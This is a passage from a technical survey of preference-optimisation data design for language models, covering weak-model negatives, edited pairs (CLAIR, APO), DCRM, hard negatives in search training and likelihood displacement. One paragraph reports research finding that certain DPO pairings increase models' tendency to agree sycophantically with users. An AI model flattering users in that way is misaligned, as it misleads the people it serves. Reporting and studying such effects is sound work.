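Both groups trained the same model with DPO, so the starting point can't explain their disagreement. The choice of benchmark probably explains part of it. Pan and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on AlpacaEval, where the preferred output had by far its largest effect. Geng and colleagues average 11 tests, of which AlpacaEval is only one. But the benchmark can't explain all of the disagreement, because the 3B-over-1.5B pairs also beat the Tülu 3 data on AlpacaEval, by 36.1 to 32.8.

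The two groups also defined a better preferred output differently. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to choose among several answers to the same prompt, so a better answer was one with a higher reward score. Geng and colleagues used answers from a larger model without selecting among them. A 72B model's answers may be more accurate than a 3B model's without having the qualities that would earn the highest reward score among five candidates.

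The disagreement about the negative is smaller than it looks. Geng and colleagues found that the size of the gap matters a great deal when the gap is small and hardly at all when it is large. Pan and colleagues say that some contrast is necessary, but that worsening the negative beyond that point brings limited returns. The results agree if the gap was already large for all four of Pan and colleagues' grades. This remains a guess, because their reward scale does not convert into GPT-4o's five-point ratings.

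### Weak-model negatives in open recipes

The Allen Institute for AI adopted delta learning for its next generation of models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the preference data for the "Think" versions, which write out long reasoning before they answer. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred output and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the negative. The developers filtered the preferred outputs for unsuitable topics and for references to other companies' models, but left the negatives unfiltered because mistakes in them might provide a useful contrast.

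Further SFT on Qwen3-32B's reasoning made their model worse, but the same texts became useful when DPO paired them with much poorer ones. They also chose this pairing because ranking answers with a judge requires a varied set of models, and few models with openly visible reasoning were available. For the "Instruct" versions, which answer without long reasoning, they combined weak-model negatives with judge-ranked pairs and found the two kinds of data complementary.

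It is unclear how many later open recipes use such negatives. According to Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, the standard open recipe in 2024 was SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, but by 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one. DPO may have a smaller part in such recipes, or none.

#### When the pair reveals its authors

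Later tests of delta learning have been less favourable. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) started with a preference data set built for a small model, OLMo2-1B, from many models' answers ranked by a judge. They kept the prompts but generated new pairs from two fixed models at a time, again treating the larger model's answer as preferred. The original data raised OLMo2-1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the fixed-model pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average. Results were similarly disappointing for six other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

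Their explanation is that a fixed pair of models lets the model in training recognise the author instead of the better answer. Suppose a stylistic feature, such as bullet points, appears in a share $p_w$ of the preferred outputs and a share $p_l$ of the negatives. If the two answers to a prompt are independent, someone who sees only this feature can identify the preferred output with accuracy

$$\frac12+\frac12\,\lvert p_w-p_l\rvert$$

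With shares of 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%. More data from the same two models does not reduce it. With many models, the same model sometimes supplies the preferred output and sometimes the negative, so the clue becomes less reliable.

Length and formatting made it easy to tell which model wrote an answer. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas in the original data the preferred output was longer in 55% of pairs. Two OLMo models wrote answers of similar length, but in one pairing Curci and colleagues examined, a simple classifier could perfectly identify which model wrote each answer from formatting alone. During training, models learned to rank the fixed pairs far more accurately than the judge-ranked ones, but training on the fixed pairs led to worse benchmark results.

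Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average gain in three of four trained models, for example from 0.82 to 2.00 points in Gemma2-2B. The gain remained well below that from judge-ranked data, so author recognition may not be the only problem. Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic clues directly and retrain, which would have been a stronger test.

Nobody has fully explained why fixed pairs worked for Geng and colleagues and failed here. The models that wrote the answers, most of the models being trained and the exact form of DPO all differed. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, in which pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions.

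DPO amplifies any difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so a pair can also teach unintended habits, as with the bold headings. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) links pairs that prefer Qwen3-32B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's, the combination used in Olmo 3, to a greater tendency to agree with users, even though the training data are neutral. Despite the title, the delta-learning runs used DPO, not the CPO loss described earlier.

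### Why this does not overturn the translation result

The chat results don't contradict the CPO experiment, in which replacing good natural negatives with noised ones removed most of the gain in translation from English, because the chat experiments compared only natural failures of varying severity. Even their worst negatives, such as a wrong sum from a 0.5B model or the lowest-scoring of 200 samples, were real answers that show how a language model fails when it attempts the task. None of the experiments tested answers with words artificially deleted and swapped.

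Chat answers also vary more in quality than translations from a strong system such as ALMA. A chat answer can be thin, badly organised, mistaken or irrelevant and still be fluent text that a model might well produce, so developers can make a negative much worse while keeping it realistic. Most of ALMA's mistakes are small, so a much worse translation has to come from a weaker system, an unlucky sample or deliberate damage.

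When translation researchers used poor natural negatives, the results resembled the chat findings. In the ALMA study that varied sample quality, rather poor negatives still produced most of the gain seen in the best setting. In both fields, low quality alone seems to do limited damage as long as the negative is a real attempt at the task.

The studies also differed in how much imitation alone helped. SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers nearly tripled the AlpacaEval win rate, which left little for the negatives to add. In translation from English, SFT on the preferred outputs slightly lowered the scores of an already strong model, so any improvement had to come from the contrast between preferred and rejected outputs. The type of negative probably matters more when imitation doesn't help. Imitation didn't help Olmo 3 either, and much poorer negatives did, but those negatives were complete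 attempts at reasoning by another model.

A very improbable negative that still has some effect under DPO might have almost none under CPO because of saturation.

Curci and colleagues' findings lend some support to the idea that the fluency shortcut explains the trouble with noise. By their formula, broken grammar in heavily noised data would be a far more reliable clue than a model's tendency to use bullet points.

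## Can deliberately edited pairs match natural ones?

Deliberately edited pairs can match natural ones when the edit is precise, but most of the good evidence comes from repairing flawed answers rather than damaging good ones. Few studies of preference optimisation have directly compared answers containing targeted damage with answers containing natural errors. The clearest comparison comes from training search models, which uses a different loss.

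A targeted edit changes one chosen thing, such as a number, a name or a required detail, and leaves the rest alone. The random deletions and swaps in the CPO experiment could fall anywhere in the sentence. Editors can damage a good output to make a negative, called editing down, or repair a flawed output to make the preferred one, called editing up.

Deleting "Just for" from the preferred railway sentence is an example of editing down. Editing up would start from the natural negative, "Today the Prague train departs from platform 7", and turn it into "Just for today, the Prague train departs from platform 7". Both pairs isolate the same missing detail, but with editing up the negative is a real attempt at the task and only the preferred output is edited.

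### Repairing the model's own answers

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) creates pairs by improving answers, using a method called CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). The model being trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt, and this answer becomes the negative. GPT-4-turbo then makes the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. Its revision becomes the preferred output.

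In one example, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama counts only two at one point in its answer, and the revision corrects the number. The revision keeps the answer's outline but also rewords several sentences and adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so it changes more than the description suggests.

The argument for CLAIR is that two separately written answers differ in many ways, most of them unrelated to why one is better. DPO can reinforce any of these differences. In one case, training on a preference for three headings over two produced answers full of headings. A revision keeps much of the original answer, so pairing the two should introduce fewer accidental differences.

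D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested this with four datasets built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The overlap column shows the tokens in both outputs as a share of those in either, and the last column counts single-character edits.

| Dataset | Preferred output | Negative | Token overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
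| Judged, on-policy | Better of two Llama answers | Worse of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
| Judged, off-policy | Better of two other models' answers | Worse of the two | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

CLAIR's pairs are the most similar, but only slightly more similar than two independent answers from Llama. The most informative comparison is with the "stronger preferred" dataset. In both datasets, Llama writes the negative and GPT-4-turbo writes the preferred output, but in CLAIR, GPT-4-turbo edits Llama's answer instead of starting afresh.

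#### Losses with a fixed direction

The same study introduces anchored preference optimisation (APO), a family of losses that control whether the probability of each output rises or falls. DPO controls only the difference between them. Writing $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the preferred output and the negative, the two main versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(\hat r_w)+\sigma(\hat r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(\hat r_w)-\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$$

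APO-zero uses separate loss terms to raise the probability of the preferred output and lower that of the negative. Each term has its strongest effect when the implicit reward is zero, as it is at the start of training, and weakens as the reward moves away from zero. APO-down lowers the probability of both outputs, but lowers the negative's more.

APO-zero makes sense when the preferred outputs are better than what the model already writes. If they are worse, raising their probability could harm the model, so APO-down is safer. This was a concern with the off-policy dataset, because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of its preferred outputs.

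#### Results and their dependence on the loss

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. Each table cell gives the largest gain in percentage points on the June version, then the largest on the August version.

| Dataset | SFT on preferred | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
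| CLAIR | 0.65 / 2.70 | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 |
| Judged, on-policy | 0.65 / 4.20 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 |
| Judged, off-policy | −1.95 / 2.85 | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 |
| Stronger preferred | 2.45 / 5.05 | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

With APO-zero, CLAIR raised the June score by 7.65 points, while GPT-4-turbo's unrevised answers lowered it by 1.70. The difference was larger in August. Imitating the unrevised answers with SFT improved the model on both versions, so the harm came from contrasting them with Llama's answers. This fits Curci and colleagues' explanation for their failed delta-learning runs, that the model learned to recognise who had written an answer. A revision that keeps much of Llama's wording makes the author harder to recognise.

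The negatives also seem to have helped in CLAIR. In the August results, SFT on the revisions gained 2.70 points and APO-zero gained 5.95. The June results are less useful for this comparison because the published SFT figures for CLAIR and for the judged on-policy data are identical, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

With DPO, however, CLAIR gained only 0.55 points in June, against 4.00 for the judged on-policy pairs. On held-out pairs, DPO behaved like APO-zero early in training and more like APO-down later, and APO-down was a poor choice for CLAIR. But in August the two datasets produced similar gains with DPO, 5.05 and 5.20 points, so the particular questions may explain much of the large June gap.

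All these gains are also biased upward, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saved 18 checkpoints per run and reported the one that scored highest on the test itself. Averaged over all checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 points on the June version and 4.39 on the August version. The best averages for the judged on-policy pairs were 1.60 and 3.06, both with APO-down. CLAIR still leads, but the gap narrows to 1.33 points on each version. On AlpacaEval, the judged on-policy pairs produced the larger gain, 7.63 points against 5.08 for CLAIR.

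CLAIR also gets more help from the stronger model, which writes the preferred outputs instead of just judging them. With a suitable loss, edited pairs can compete with pairs of natural answers, but this experiment does not show that they are generally better.

The experiment used losses with a reference model. CPO has no reference model, so it would weight CLAIR pairs quite differently. Llama's own answers start with a much higher probability than GPT-4-turbo's revisions, and on held-out pairs they were still more likely after training. Under CPO, such a pair would therefore count as badly misranked and get a large weight, whereas the loss may saturate on a scrambled pair and give it little weight.

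### Measuring useful and accidental differences

The reasoning behind CLAIR implies that a good pair has a large quality gap but few other differences. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turn this into a score, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM}(y_w,y_l)=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-\tfrac12}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the quality gap according to a reward model, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits between the two outputs, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The 1 keeps the denominator from reaching zero.

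Huang and Goyal used DPO to train LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct on several datasets built from 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For the single-source datasets, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers from one model. The table gives average DCRM, rescaled for readability, and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

| Source of the pairs | Llama 2: DCRM | Llama 2: win rate | Llama 3.2: DCRM | Llama 3.2: win rate |
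|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.57 | – | 14.15 |
| The trained model itself | 4.54 | 22.36 | 7.53 | 22.80 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.87 | 15.89 | 3.15 | 24.57 |
| Mistral | 1.59 | 15.49 | 1.68 | 19.43 |
| Gemma 2 and Mistral, higher score preferred | 1.13 | 14.13 | 1.17 | 20.01 |
| Gemma 2 and Mistral, Gemma always preferred | 0.43 | 13.26 | 0.44 | 10.31 |

The last two datasets contain the same answers and differ only in which one is preferred. Gemma had the higher-scoring answer about 70% of the time, so always preferring it gave many pairs the wrong label. It also made Gemma's style a reliable clue to which answer was preferred. Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and the trained model learned to use more emojis too.

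Across these and other datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate. The correlation was 0.43 for the quality gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for log-probability difference. The combined score is therefore only a little more informative than the log-probability difference. The datasets also differed in who wrote the answers, which could have affected the results directly.

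A second experiment avoids part of this problem by choosing different pairs from the same pool of answers. Huang and Goyal chose the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. For Llama 2's own answers, this reduced the average edit distance from 427 to 370 tokens and the log-probability difference from 32.5 to 23.9. The quality gap also shrank by about a tenth. They report better performance in every setting they tried, which suggests that a closer match can be worth a smaller quality gap.

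They did not score noised text, but the formula shows how it might score. If each word counts as a token, the noised railway sentence is three edits from the preferred one, and the natural negative is seven. Suppose the log-probabilities are the invented ones from the discussion of saturation: −30 for the preferred output, −34 for the natural negative and −90 for the noised one. The denominator is then 12 for the natural pair and 64 for the noised pair, so the noised pair would need a numerator more than five times as large to get the same score. The version without "Just for" is also three edits from the preferred sentence, but if its log-probability gap were 4, its denominator would be 8.

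DCRM would thus tend to favour a small, plausible edit over random noise. However, it does not measure plausibility directly, so a noised sentence could still score well if the reference model assigned it a fairly high probability.

### Damage aimed at one requirement

Search models allow an unusually direct comparison between natural and artificial negatives. A search model learns to place a query closer to a relevant document than to irrelevant ones, which serve as the negatives. Because the model learns to rank text rather than write it, the results apply to preference optimisation only by analogy.

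In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used real documents that looked relevant to a query but had no relevance label as natural negatives. To make artificial ones, they gave a strong language model the query and a relevant document and asked it to write a misleading alternative. The table shows results on four datasets, measured by NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the results.

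| Negatives | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Artificial only, simple prompt | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Natural and artificial, simple prompt | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| CausalNeg | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

Training only on the simple artificial negatives failed almost completely, even though a capable model had written them and they were fluent, so fluent negatives can evidently be as unhelpful as broken ones. Adding these artificial negatives to natural ones hurt performance on three of the four datasets.

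Many artificial documents did not address the query at all, which was part of the problem. About 24% of the artificial documents fell into clusters that contained no real documents. These were more often vague, off-topic or limited to general background. The artificial documents that resembled real ones more often stayed on topic but got a specific fact wrong, such as the entity or the date.

The other problem was that the artificial negatives had a recognisable style. During training, the weight on the average artificial negative fell from 0.058 to about 0.00004, while natural negatives kept a substantial weight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the search model had learned to recognise machine-written documents without checking their relevance. The gradients from the artificial negatives stayed large but pointed less and less towards separating relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

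CausalNeg tries to fix both problems. A language model first works out which requirements the relevant document meets in answering the query, then rewrites the document so that it fails one of them. An extra term in the training loss spreads out the artificial negatives' similarity scores, so that the scores reveal less about where a document came from. The full method beat natural negatives alone by 1.0 to 3.0 points.

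This comparison changes both the edits and the loss, so the gain cannot be attributed to the targeted edits alone. CausalNeg also uses artificial negatives alongside natural ones, so it provides evidence that good edits can supplement natural negatives, but not that they can replace them.

### Imitating the mistakes of a real model

Information extraction lets developers control edits closely because the output is a list. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026), a model reads two accounts of the same subject and lists the statements that agree, those that conflict and those found in only one account. The correct list is the preferred output, and the negative is normally a wrong list from LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model. If no suitable wrong list is available, the researchers remove, add or replace items in the correct one.

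To make the damage believable, they take the wrong items from the same two accounts. In the conflict task, for example, two statements that agree can appear as a false conflict. They also try to prevent the model from using length as a clue. When a small-model negative leaves out or adds items, its length can differ from that of the correct list by at most a quarter or one item, whichever is larger, so the limit for a list of eight items is two. About half of the target mix is replacements, which keep the length roughly the same.

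These are sensible precautions, but the study has no ablation comparing the small model's mistakes with the artificial ones, or careful edits with careless ones. The overall DPO results were also modest. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen-3-8B, out of 100, which combine the share of correct items the model finds with the share of its items that are correct.

| Training | Agreement | Conflict | Only in first account | Only in second account |
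|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, best prompt | 40.71 | 22.72 | 63.66 | 64.48 |
| DPO | 46.34 | 18.62 | 65.84 | 67.18 |
| SFT | 59.98 | 50.82 | 79.31 | 81.49 |

DPO made the model worse at finding conflicts, while SFT on the same correct lists more than doubled its score. Hossain and Karmaker suspect that when two lists differ in only a few items, DPO gets a weak signal about which items to correct. Plausible negatives of similar length therefore don't guarantee that DPO will succeed, especially where SFT already works well.

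#### Near-misses in mathematics

Mathematical solutions can go wrong at a single step, so they are also good candidates for targeted edits. *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) uses only natural negatives but selects ones with the kind of flaw an editor might introduce.

In one example, John buys four notebooks at $3 each, gets a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The flawed solution correctly calculates the discounted price of $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 from $20 and gives his change as $8.00 instead of $9.20.

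To find such solutions, Lu and colleagues built a program that scores six kinds of error, including missing steps, contradictions and wrong formulas. They excluded solutions that were hopelessly wrong and kept negatives with moderate error scores and at least one clear fault in structure or logic. They obtained roughly 10,000 pairs from about 600,000 solutions generated by a seven-billion-parameter model. The baseline used random pairs from the same pool, where only the final answer determined which solution was preferred.

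The table gives accuracy in per cent for three models with 1.5 billion parameters. The problems in MATH are harder than those in GSM8K.

| Starting model | Test | Before DPO | Random pairs | Selected near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 after mathematical SFT | MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 after mathematical SFT | GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
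| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

Near-misses beat random pairs by 1.6 to 3.0 points in every row. The standard deviations over repeated runs were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But the method also selected more coherent preferred solutions and gave some pairs up to four times the weight of others, so the near-miss negatives may explain only part of the improvement.

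The notebook example also shows where an edited negative could have an advantage. The preferred solution calculates the discount on the whole purchase, whereas the flawed one first calculates it per notebook. That method is valid, so DPO lowers the probability of several correct steps before it reaches the mistake. If an editor copied the preferred solution and changed only the final subtraction, the two solutions would first differ at the error, but Lu and colleagues do not test this.

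### Altered images and unrelated photographs

When training models that answer questions about pictures, researchers can keep the answer the same and change the picture. The model learns to give the correct answer a higher probability with the right picture than with a wrong one. The negative is the wrong picture, which is part of the input. It can be artificial, such as a cropped picture or one altered by a diffusion process, or natural, meaning another photograph.

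Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, propose using three real photographs for each training example, chosen to differ from the original in meaning and from one another. The table compares this choice with others by the share of MMHal-Bench answers that contain hallucinations, where lower is better.

| Negative images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
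|---|---|---|---|
| One diffusion image | 14.89% | 21.28% | 49.81% |
| One diffusion image, two selected photographs | 12.50% | 14.58% | 33.33% |
| One cropped image, one diffusion image, one selected photograph | 13.54% | 17.70% | 35.42% |
| Random photographs | 16.67% | 16.67% | 36.46% |
| Three selected photographs | 11.46% | 13.54% | 32.29% |

The method with a single diffusion image usually did worst, but it also had fewer negatives and different training settings. Comparing the second and last rows is fairer, because one selected photograph replaces the diffusion image and the number of negatives stays at three. The hallucination rate falls by 1.04 points in each of the three models, which is a difference of one answer on MMHal-Bench's 96 questions.

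The gaps were somewhat larger on other tests. On HallusionBench, which tests for visual and factual errors, the same replacement raised LLaVA's accuracy from 52.57% to 57.52%, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B's only from 65.19% to 65.51%. Real photographs were not reliably better. On MMHal-Bench, random photographs did worse than the two mixed sets for two of the three models, and photographs chosen for their similarity to the original did worse than both sets for the 3B model. How Li and colleagues selected the images mattered at least as much as whether the images were real.

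### A good review by the wrong person

In personalised writing, a negative example can be well written. If a model is learning to write book reviews in one person's style, an excellent review by someone else can still be a suitable negative.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, compared real reviews by other users with negatives sampled from a language model. They call the sampled negatives synthetic, but these count as natural here because they were meant to be suitable reviews. The comparison shows whether model outputs can replace human ones, but it does not test deliberate damage.

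They trained LLaMA2-7B on Amazon book reviews and measured how similar its output was to the user's real review. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, while METEOR also credits related word forms and synonyms. Three of the five preference methods are shown here.

| Method | ROUGE-1, other users' reviews | ROUGE-1, model outputs | METEOR, other users' reviews | METEOR, model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
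| DPO | 0.360 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.314 |
| UG | 0.377 | 0.383 | 0.339 | 0.301 |
| EG-UG | 0.375 | 0.386 | 0.344 | 0.299 |

UG and EG-UG are Jin and colleagues' own methods for selecting pairs. UG chooses pairs with the largest difference in ROUGE, and EG-UG also considers how the model currently ranks the two outputs. Model outputs led to higher ROUGE-1 with four of the five methods and lower METEOR with four. Jin and colleagues conclude that model outputs can be effective substitutes for real reviews, but this depends on which metric one trusts. This may be another case of metric interference, because UG and EG-UG use ROUGE to select training pairs, and both gained on ROUGE but lost on METEOR.

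### Features of the edits that worked

Plausibility is the best-supported condition for edited negatives to work. In search training, vague and off-topic documents failed as negatives, while the successful method kept the subject and broke one requirement. The mathematical near-misses also support this condition, although they were not made by editing. Random word noise in translation usually produces implausible negatives.

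There is also good evidence that a superficial difference from the preferred example can spoil a plausible negative. Search models learned to spot machine-written documents, and a model trained to prefer Gemma over Mistral learned to use emojis. CLAIR reduces such differences by keeping some of the original wording. Matching the length, as in the extraction task, is an easy precaution, but nobody has measured its effect there.

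The case for copying errors that the trained model makes is harder to assess. CLAIR's negatives contain such errors automatically, but so do those in the "stronger preferred" dataset, which harmed the model. Real errors are therefore not enough if the pair also contains many irrelevant differences. For artificial negatives, imitating real errors is still mostly a design choice, both in the extraction study and in SignDPO, which trained a language model to reproduce a sign-language translator's mistakes.

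None of these experiments covers summarisation, where an editor could change only a name or date in an accurate summary. They also don't add targeted edits to the CPO translation experiment, which would show how much of the damage there came from the edits being artificial and how much from their being crude.

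## What goes wrong when the negative is almost as good as the preferred output?

An editor can make a negative that differs from the preferred output by one word, and strong translation systems often produce such pairs without editing. Lowering the probability of the whole negative also lowers the probability of the wording it shares with the preferred output. Under CPO, the model usually translates about as accurately as before but in a different style. Under plain DPO, it may stop producing usable text or do the opposite of what its developers wanted.

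### How one wrong word affects its neighbours

A negative for the preferred railway sentence, "Just for today, the train to Prague leaves from platform 7", might differ only in having "from Prague" instead of "to Prague". As in any pair, the upward push on the preferred sentence and the downward push on the negative cancel up to the first difference. Both sentences then continue with "Prague leaves from platform 7", but the model predicts these words from slightly different contexts, so the pushes no longer cancel exactly.

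Suppose the model gives "Prague" a probability of $p_w=0.98$ after "train to" and $p_l=0.90$ after "train from". The push on a token is proportional to one minus its probability, so the preferred output pushes "Prague" up with a strength of 0.02 and the negative pushes it down with a strength of 0.10. If the model treats the two contexts almost alike, both pushes act on nearly the same parameters, and the net push is about

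$$(1-p_w)-(1-p_l)=p_l-p_w=-0.08$$

before multiplying by $\beta$ and the pair's weight. "Prague" is right in both sentences, yet it loses probability. The same happens to any shared word that is easier to predict after the correct text than after the error, which should be common in a good translator. Arka Pal and others analysed pairs with a single differing token in *Smaug* (2024) and suggested that a small edit distance causes the probability of preferred outputs to fall.

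An SFT term can outweigh the contrastive term's downward push on a shared word. With $\beta=0.1$ and a weight of one half, the contrastive push on "Prague" is $0.05\times(-0.08)=-0.004$, while CPO's SFT term pushes the word up with a strength of 0.02. With these invented numbers, the net push is upward under CPO but downward under DPO, which has no SFT term.

### Over-rejection in X-ALMA

In *X-ALMA*, Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) extended the ALMA translation model from six languages to 50 and found that most preference losses damaged it. Their negatives were translations from the model after SFT. The preferred outputs were human references and, for languages with plenty of data, GPT-4o's revisions of those translations. The preferred and rejected translations often differed by only a few words.

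They compared losses on Estonian, Finnish, Japanese, Georgian, Korean and Chinese. SimPO uses no reference model and divides each output's log-probability by its length. ARPO is their own variant of CPO. XCOMET-XL is a smaller version of XCOMET.

| Training | From English: BLEU | From English: COMET-22 | From English: XCOMET-XL | Into English: BLEU | Into English: XCOMET-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
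| SFT only | 26.5 | 90.1 | 80.3 | 32.1 | 77.4 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 | 7.1 | 64.6 |
| DPO with SFT term | 23.5 | 90.2 | 80.0 | 27.8 | 77.4 |
| SimPO | 0.0 | 16.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| SimPO with SFT term | 23.3 | 89.7 | 78.7 | 26.6 | 76.5 |
| CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 | 79.9 | 26.5 | 77.0 |
| ARPO | 27.8 | 90.6 | 81.3 | 32.2 | 78.4 |

Plain DPO and SimPO left the model unable to translate from English. CPO kept COMET-22 at 90.2 but lowered BLEU by 4.3 points, well over the 2.34-point difference needed for 80% agreement with human judges. Only BLEU depends on matching the reference's exact words, which suggests that the model kept the meaning and changed the wording. The original CPO experiment showed a similar split between the two metrics.

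Xu and colleagues call this over-rejection. In their account, the model learns to avoid everything about the negative, including the style it shares with the preferred output. They found many of CPO's reworded translations accurate, but argue that large shifts in style also introduce some errors. They don't count these errors or report human ratings, so the evidence that CPO changed the style is stronger than the evidence that it made the translations worse.

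Part of their mathematical argument is also doubtful. They argue that a pair of nearly identical outputs is hard to learn from because the difference in reward is close to zero and the DPO loss stays near $-\log\sigma(0)\approx0.69$. But such a pair still has a weight of one half in the gradient, so training continues to push the two rewards apart.

Who wrote each text may matter as much as how similar the texts are. The model wrote every negative, and a person or GPT-4o wrote or revised every preferred output, so the model could reduce the loss by moving away from its own usual wording. This probably happened in the ALMA run that always preferred human references to machine translations. Varying the similarity of the pairs while keeping the same writers would have separated the two explanations, but Xu and colleagues did not do this.

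### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied likelihood displacement, the more general problem of preferred outputs becoming less likely while the loss improves. DPO only requires the gap between the two outputs to grow, so both can lose probability as long as the negative loses more. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to outputs as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

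In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten such prompts.

| Model | Preferred token and negative | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
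| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The first row is harmless, since "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the other rows, the preferred token and the negative have similar meanings, and some probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

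#### Why "Yes" can gain when "No" beats "Never"

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and each possible next token as another list. To get a token's logit, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the negative token's list. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and what remains may point towards an unrelated token.

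In this invented example, each word is represented by two numbers, the first for negation and the second for brevity. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, 1), and the table shows one deliberately large step in that direction.

| Token | Numbers | Change in logit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | +0.5 | 50% | 31% |
| Never | (1.5, 0) | −0.75 | 10% | 2% |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +1.5 | 40% | 67% |

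"No" was five times as likely as "Never" before the step and is about 17 times as likely after it, so the loss has improved. But "Yes" gained the most, because the step moved away from negation. The example leaves out changes to the tokens' own lists, which training also adjusts and which would help "No".

#### Measuring the risk with CHES

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Write $a_w$ for the sum of the model's hidden embeddings at every position in the preferred output and $a_l$ for the same sum over the negative:

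$$\text{CHES}=\langle a_w,a_l\rangle-\lVert a_w\rVert^2$$

The angle brackets stand for the same multiply-and-add operation. A higher score means that the outputs are more similar and, according to the theory, that the preferred output's probability falls further. If $a_w=(3,4)$, a negative with the sum (4, −3) scores −25, one with (3, 3) scores −4, and one with (6, 8), which points in the same direction as $a_w$ but is twice as long, scores +25. Long negatives therefore tend to score high, so Razin and colleagues use a length-corrected version to filter data.

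The derivation assumes that training can change the hidden embeddings freely, and it sets a set of varying coefficients to one, so its predictions need to be checked against real training. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two chat data sets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by CHES. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on separate groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Preferred outputs lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one.

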